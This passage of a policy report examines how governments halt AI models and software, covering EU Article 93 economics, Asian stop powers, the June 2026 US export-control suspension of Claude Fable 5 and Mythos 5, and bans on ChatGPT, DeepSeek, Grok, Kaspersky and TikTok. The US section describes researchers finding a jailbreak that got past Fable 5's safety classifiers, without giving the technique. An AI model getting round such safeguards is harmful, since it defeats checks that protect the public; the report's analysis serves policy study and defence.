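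This exaggerates the cost of the withdrawal, because the developer also saves money while the model is offline, mainly on the computing power needed to serve EU customers. The cost is the profit it loses, which is the lost sales minus the expenses that stop. The developer can't recover money already spent on training, so that shouldn't count as a saving.

| What the developer loses | Loss per month | Months offline that equal the maximum fine |
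|---|---|---|
| All EU sales | €333 million | 1.8 |
| Profit of 60% of sales | €200 million | 3 |
| Profit of 30% of sales | €100 million | 6 |
| Profit of 10% of sales | €33 million | 18 |

These figures assume that sales stop during the withdrawal and recover fully afterwards. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the developer's other models, and larger if they switched permanently to a competitor.

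The fine is also uncertain, and €600 million is the maximum. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine is €150 million, which equals about two weeks of EU sales or, at a 30% profit margin, six weeks of lost profit. But before the developer breaks any rule, a withdrawal is uncertain too. If the developer thinks the two are equally likely, both expected costs fall by the same proportion and the break-even times in the table stay the same. Uncertainty makes withdrawal a stronger threat relative to a fine only once the Commission is ready to require it, when a fine may still be years away.

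The same arithmetic exposes a weakness in Article 93. Suppose the Commission requests a withdrawal and the developer, with a 30% profit margin, refuses. It keeps €1.2 billion a year of EU profit and risks one fine of up to €600 million for the refusal, on top of any fine for the original breach. If it expects the withdrawal to last more than six months, refusing is cheaper. Even a maximum fine every year would leave it €600 million a year better off than obeying. More generally, if E is the yearly profit from the model in the EU, W the worldwide turnover and t the expected length of the withdrawal in years, a single maximum fine is too small to make obeying worthwhile when

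t × E > 0.03 × W.

A large developer would probably still obey, because business customers would be nervous about relying on a model the Commission had told it to withdraw. But the Commission can't count on that market pressure for a model that people use privately.

The result also depends on what else the developer sells. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. If such a company had the same €4 billion of EU sales from its model, the model would have to be offline for 27 months before the company lost €9 billion in sales. A fine can therefore be the heavier sanction for a conglomerate, while a withdrawal is usually heavier for a company that depends on one model for its revenue.

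### China, South Korea and Vietnam

In China, companies offering generative AI to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators, who can in effect block a release by refusing the filing. Once a service is running, regulators can order its suspension if the company refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

Perez argues that China built these rules mainly to control information, and the details support this. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and may have to retrain the model. Officials assess filings against technical requirements that don't include the ability to stop the model. The only suspension these requirements provide for is of a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

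Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. A company that discovers a major security threat must limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service. Regulators can suspend new registrations, which limits the spread of a risky service without cutting off existing users. If the company refuses to make corrections, they can stop the service completely. App stores must refuse or remove offending apps, which gives the authorities some leverage even when the developer won't cooperate.

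South Korea has two powers to stop an AI system, and the faster one comes from an older law on digital services. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The agency does not have to find a breach first, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function its system doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no specialised body is responsible for it.

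The newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties. A company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. The minister must investigate before issuing an order, so the power is better suited to a company that neglects its risk management than to a model that is already causing harm.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he examined. The drawback is that these powers usually apply only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the authorities can request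 their suspension if they pose a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

### How rare these powers are

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding stop requirements. Six of these are EU, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese laws. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, is much narrower. If a business modifies an AI system it has licensed so that the system can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the business must stop using the system, though everyone else can continue to use it.

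Perez included a requirement in the survey if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to stop. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws address stopping a system while it runs. The others mostly block a service or a particular use. Article 93 of the EU Act is the only binding provision in the survey aimed at the general-purpose model on which other products are built.

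The figure of seven out of forty somewhat understates how common these powers are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or voluntary company commitments that could hardly contain a binding order. Seven of the other 18 have a stop requirement. The survey also leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI, such as the permit rules that California used against Cruise and the data-protection law that Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023.

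## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Article 93, so the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's Claude models off the market in June 2026. These controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Customers lost access to both models within five hours of the order, which stayed in force for 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

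### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch for requests involving potentially harmful hacking and stop the model from answering them.

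Within two days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round these safeguards. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

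Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, also reports that officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down itself and that the company refused. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation. The deadline thus came before the formal order.

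The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, but it did not tell the company to shut the models down. Herrera and Nolan report that Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties for disobeying.

The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable model after these two. Customers could use those instead, but Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses with Fable 5 built into their own software might first need to check that a replacement met their promises to customers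 and their industry's rules.

### The is-informed letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually restricts exports by publishing a rule that applies to every company. With an is-informed letter, it privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. They often come shortly before a public rule.

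The letter imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already on sale. Such a requirement works as a ban until the government grants a licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

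The letter stretched these powers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce did not yet have this power.

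The range of people covered was also new. Commerce had typically used is-informed letters to stop sales to named customers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, so the same restriction applied to a British accountant in Chicago and a Chinese intelligence officer.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible but thought much depended on what Commerce was controlling. The model weights are the clearest fit, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Commerce could arguably control dangerous answers too, since export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. But to block all foreign use, it would have to argue that Anthropic's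 safeguards were too weak to keep those answers from getting out. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

The government never published the letter, so outsiders at first had to guess its legal basis. The letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX, by contrast, was public and described the evidence for acting.

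### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, made most of the government's public case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the bypass could make Fable 5 help operate a cyber weapon, and that the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company's later tests support this. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

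Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software should be able to ask.

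If weaker models could do the same work, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little of what Amazon had demonstrated. The government's better argument was that a bypass might also unlock more dangerous abilities. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and a safeguard that had failed on a minor request might fail on a serious one. An administration official made a version of this argument to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

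But nobody had shown that the bypass reached those abilities. Before the release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually. It objected to the order mainly because every model has narrow bypasses, so treating one as grounds for a ban would stop nearly all releases by every frontier developer.

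Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. If the government's account is right, the order was partly a response to the company's attitude and is harder to describe as purely preventive.

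### How the ban ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts think this is impossible with current methods.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online for users worldwide on 1 July.

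By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's specialists did not share its view that the original safeguards were too weak.

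Anthropic also made four commitments. It would:

- give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

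The classifier dealt with one technique, so the government accepted much less than a model whose safeguards nobody could bypass. The government never published conditions for the models' return, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier mattered compared with the commitments. Some of the commitments continued nearly two years of work between Anthropic and the government, but the company described others as new. Most of the commitments concern future models and have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on.

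Both sides also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to safety. Anthropic had filed to go public, and Bove observes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at any time. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Many observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. In February 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought contract terms barring the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American company. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right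 to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way.

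A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order, and there is some evidence of a separate security concern. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the firm's access soon after the government asked. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

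It also matters that the complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Anthropic itself had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that repeatedly calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks. Quartz (2026)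 reported that the administration approved a broad release on 8 July and that the public launch began the next day.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before public release |
| Form | Binding export-control letter | Request |
| Customers with access | None for the first two weeks | About 20 partners |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
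| What ended it | New classifier and commitments | Government approval |

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the GPT-5.6 delay answered whether Anthropic was getting special treatment or the whole industry faced a new policy. The delay is good evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general, but it doesn't settle whether they treated OpenAI and Anthropic equally. OpenAI agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic, according to the government, had refused one. OpenAI also decided after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product people already use. The most likely explanation is that the security concern was genuine, but bad relations with Anthropic made officials quicker to use a drastic remedy against it.

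### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

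One section of the executive order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. That disclaimer covers only the one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still act against Anthropic. The executive order was not the legal basis for that action or for OpenAI's delay. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary testing agreements between developers and the government, the first from 2024.

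Before the shutdown, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that the order continued the administration's preference for governing through broad executive discretion. Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the government declined to publish it. In October, Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, in which Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner wrote that, because the framework was still secret, it was unclear which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

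Conner had set out the fuller argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government removed one developer's models, had a second developer limit its release before approving the full launch, and wrote a secret framework for later models. No single step amounts to licensing, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without a law from Congress. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but worries about abuse. Under secret rules, for instance, the government could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats.

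*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a conclusion similar to that of the president's opponents. It calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration insists that the framework is voluntary, as HSF Kramer (2026) notes, and in form it is, since no published rule forbids a developer to release a model without review. But a developer that refuses a request knows that an export-control letter could follow the same day, as it did for Anthropic. In practice this is close to the FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials, except that the FDA publishes its grounds for objecting and lists what the company must correct. Conner is therefore right about the effect, but "licensing" suggests a more orderly system than the one in place in June, because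 an applicant for a licence knows what to apply for.

### Speed, scope and missing criteria

The case is the clearest proof so far that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter and about a day after Jassy's call. Restoring the model took longer because Anthropic brought back its own services first, then the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

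Stopping a model this quickly also leaves users no time to prepare. Even the emergency order against phenformin gave patients 90 days to switch. Fable 5's users got no such period, even though nobody had shown that the bypass had harmed anyone.

Lutnick's order, as written, was a partial ban that left Americans free to use both models. It became total because Anthropic could not separate Americans from everyone else that evening. The same would happen if an order barred children from a model whose developer doesn't check ages. A regulator that wants a partial ban therefore needs to find out first whether the developer can enforce it and how long that would take. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

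Banning only cybersecurity use might have done less damage. Fable 5 already diverted suspicious requests to a weaker model, so the government could have asked Anthropic to divert all cybersecurity requests until it had fixed the bypass. Some could still have reached Fable 5, because the bypass got past the classifiers that recognise such requests. But Anthropic's eventual fix was a better classifier of the same kind, and writers, chemists and accountants could have kept using the model in the meantime.

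There was no licence to revoke, and a fine was not a realistic alternative because the government had not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking any rule before the letter arrived. The penalties Lutnick mentioned were for disobeying the letter.

The lack of a rule also meant that other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid a ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". A developer preparing a model about as capable as Mythos 5 that summer would have known from press reports that the government expected to see such models first, but the test for deciding which ones qualified was classified. The developer would not have known how serious a bypass had to be to justify a shutdown, or how long it would have to fix one. The safest course was to show the model to officials early and do whatever they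 asked. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." A ban imposed this way deters companies from defying officials more than from releasing unsafe models.

The Commerce Department could have reduced the uncertainty without a new law. Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and how likely other models were to face the same restrictions. Mayer Brown proposed using an existing category of temporary export controls to tell all developers which technical thresholds concern the government.

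Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easily others could discover them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same work. It might score higher on effort if the prompting was simple. The government might have scored the bypass differently, but Anthropic would then have known which score it had to lower to get its models back online.

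## Bans on software people already use: ChatGPT in Italy, Kaspersky and TikTok

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the Commerce Department's letter took it offline. Governments have also banned software that people had used for months or years. In 2023 Italy stopped ChatGPT with an order to OpenAI, which runs it. In 2024 the United States banned the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky by ending its sales and then its updates. In 2025 the United States tried to remove the Chinese-owned video app TikTok through a law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines.

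### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante opened an investigation at the same time, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and also that ChatGPT did not check users' ages.

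The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law. It did not require OpenAI to shut ChatGPT down, but a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked everyone in Italy. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had the same effect three years later.

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority published nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the ban would lift once it had done so. Among other things, it had to:

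- explain on its website how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people in Italy object to this use, and have false statements about them corrected or erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

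The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban began. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had a public list of what it needed to do. Most of the items were notices, forms and links, which a company can add to a website in a few weeks. The age check relied on the age users typed in. The hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data from the internet at all, was still open when the service came back.

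The authority answered that question much later, on 2 November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. It announced the decision that December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the alleged breaches, which included training without a legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 data breach and failing to run the publicity campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. If so, four weeks offline had cost it very little in sales and the fine was a much heavier penalty than the ban, whereas Boeing lost more from being banned than from being fined.

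A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of the country where that office is. The court held that the Italian authority had lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the court did not find OpenAI innocent and looked at only the first of its ten grounds of appeal.

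It mattered a great deal that the ban came sooner than the fine. The Italian authority banned ChatGPT when OpenAI had no office in the EU and any national authority could act against it. The fine came 19 months later, after the company had moved under another regulator's supervision. An Italian emergency order might still be possible today, because the GDPR lets any national authority take temporary measures for up to three months in exceptional cases.

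### How the ban affected programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They tracked more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For each user they recorded whether the person had produced anything on each of the four working days from 3 April, and on the same days of the previous week. They then estimated the effect of the ban as

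effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the other three countries).

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out.

The ban had no clear effect on output overall, but less experienced programmers (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) produced more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of about 23%, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they suggested. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but seemed to close fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

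Some of these results are weak. The study tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that a few will look significant by chance. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this, the higher acceptance rate among less experienced programmers held up well, but their increase in output was only borderline significant. The result for experienced programmers was no longer significant.

One explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often wrote faulty code, and beginners lost time because they could not spot the errors. Another is that using ChatGPT distracted them. The data are consistent with both.

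People often cite a much more dramatic figure from the first version of the study. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. This figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users make a release on a given day, and the broader measures of output did not fall significantly. The 2024 version of the study replaces the 2023 version.

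Both versions found that Italians looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. Searches don't prove that people used VPNs, but the number of Italians connecting to the anonymity network Tor through its harder-to-block entry points also rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so a ban probably restricts office workers more than people at home.

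The study is a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban today. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, the measurements cover less than a week, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Programmers now rely on models for far more of their work, though they also have more alternatives if a government bans only one.

### DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's ban on ChatGPT worked because OpenAI chose to comply. In January 2025 the same authority used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The authority asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether it was stored in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

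DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores a day earlier, which prevented new downloads, but people who already had the app could generally keep using it, and DeepSeek's website stayed reachable from Italy. The order also did not affect copies of the model. DeepSeek had published the weights, and other companies were already offering the model on their own servers. The authority could have fined DeepSeek for disobeying, but a company with no office or assets in the EU has little reason to pay.

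Governments can enforce a ban without the developer's cooperation by having internet providers block the service. Indonesia did this to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to xAI and to X, the social network where many of the images appeared, but was dissatisfied because their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

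The blocks were incomplete, since Malaysians could still use Grok inside X, which stayed online. Within days, X restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California were investigating Grok at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the two blocks contributed to X's decision. Even an incomplete block can put pressure on a company that wants to keep a market and avoid similar blocks elsewhere.

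### Kaspersky: ending sales, then updates

The US ban on Kaspersky did not depend on any breach of the law. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from countries it lists as foreign adversaries if they pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security. The *Final Determination* (2024) by the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is based on what Kaspersky could do. Russian law obliges the company to help the Russian security service. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, so Kaspersky could steal files, plant malicious software or withhold updates from chosen customers. The agency considered how well the software caught viruses irrelevant.

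The case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred it to Commerce in August 2021, and Kaspersky received a provisional decision in October 2023. The company proposed several safeguards, including changes to its American staffing. Commerce rejected them, partly because employees in Russia would still have had technical access to American computers, and announced the ban on 20 June 2024. This was slow for a risk the government considered unacceptable, but Kaspersky could answer the case against it, a chance Anthropic did not get before Lutnick's letter.

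The ban took effect in two stages. From 20 July Kaspersky could not sign up new American customers. From 29 September, just over three months after the announcement, it could not send updates to existing ones, and nobody could resell its antivirus software or build it into another product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) says the delay was meant to give customers time to find a replacement.

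Ending updates disables antivirus software gradually. The program detects much malicious software by its signature, a pattern found in files that researchers have already identified as harmful. Criminals keep releasing new malware, so the company has to keep sending new signatures. Without them, the program still runs and detects older malware, but it misses more new malware each week. Kaspersky also had to switch off the online service that checks suspicious files, and it could no longer repair faults in the program.

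The US government banned Kaspersky's software partly because Russia could leave Americans exposed by withholding updates. The ban itself cut off updates for everyone who kept the program, but these customers knew in advance when their protection would lapse. Cutting off updates also made the program less dangerous as a spying tool, since Kaspersky could no longer use them to send new code to customers' computers.

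The ban did not penalise people who kept using the program, though they did so at their own risk. It also let Kaspersky keep selling purely informational services, such as training and reports on hackers. But it covered Kaspersky software inside other companies' products, where customers might not know they had it. For example, Broadcom's *End-of-Sale End-of-Support Information for Kaspersky Antivirus* told users of one of its Symantec security products that their Kaspersky updates would end on 29 September at the latest.

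Ten days before the deadline, Kaspersky sent its customers a final update that deleted its own program and installed UltraAV, an American product. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* put the number of affected computers at nearly 1 million. Some owners were alarmed, including one quoted by The Hacker News (2024) who "found a program I didn't download". Kaspersky said it sent the update to avoid a gap in protection, according to TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban*.

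The government had ordered only a withdrawal, but this update made it close to a full recall. Like Tesla's Autosteer update, the Kaspersky update probably reached most users. But it worked only because Kaspersky cooperated and had the deep access to people's computers that had worried the government. A company that was really working for a hostile state could have used its last update to do harm.

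A fine would not have helped, because Commerce was not accusing Kaspersky of a breach and paying one would not have freed the company from Russia's control. The ban led Kaspersky to lose its American business. Kaspersky (2024) said it would wind down its US operations and cut its American jobs.

### TikTok: a ban that nobody enforced

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American business. Lawmakers were concerned that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. If ByteDance did not sell, the law would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok and hosting companies from keeping it online. The law rules out action against individual users, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's document site.

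The law sets a fine of up to $5,000 for each American who uses or updates the app because of a violation. SiliconANGLE's *TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026) puts TikTok's American audience at 200 million people. If a violation involved all of them, the maximum fine would be $5,000 × 200 million, or $1 trillion. Even if a company thought it had only a one in 10,000 chance of paying that amount, its expected fine would be $100 million.

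The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. On the evening of 18 January, TikTok shut down its service for American users, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Donald Trump, who would take office on 20 January, promised to delay the ban and protect the companies from penalties. TikTok restored its service about half a day after the shutdown.

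On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February. People who already had the app could use it as usual, but nobody could download or update it. Apple and Google had no part in the dispute over TikTok's ownership, so their caution is good evidence that such large fines can strongly influence a company, even when the president has said he won't collect them.

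Apple and Google restored TikTok after the Justice Department gave them written assurances. Engadget's *the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* reports that the department told both companies they could serve TikTok "without incurring any legal liability". In a later letter to Google, the department went further, "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims the government might have had. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so without this waiver, a future attorney general could have sued over the whole period. The letters cut the chance of a fine to almost nothing, so even a potential $1 trillion fine was no longer a deterrent.

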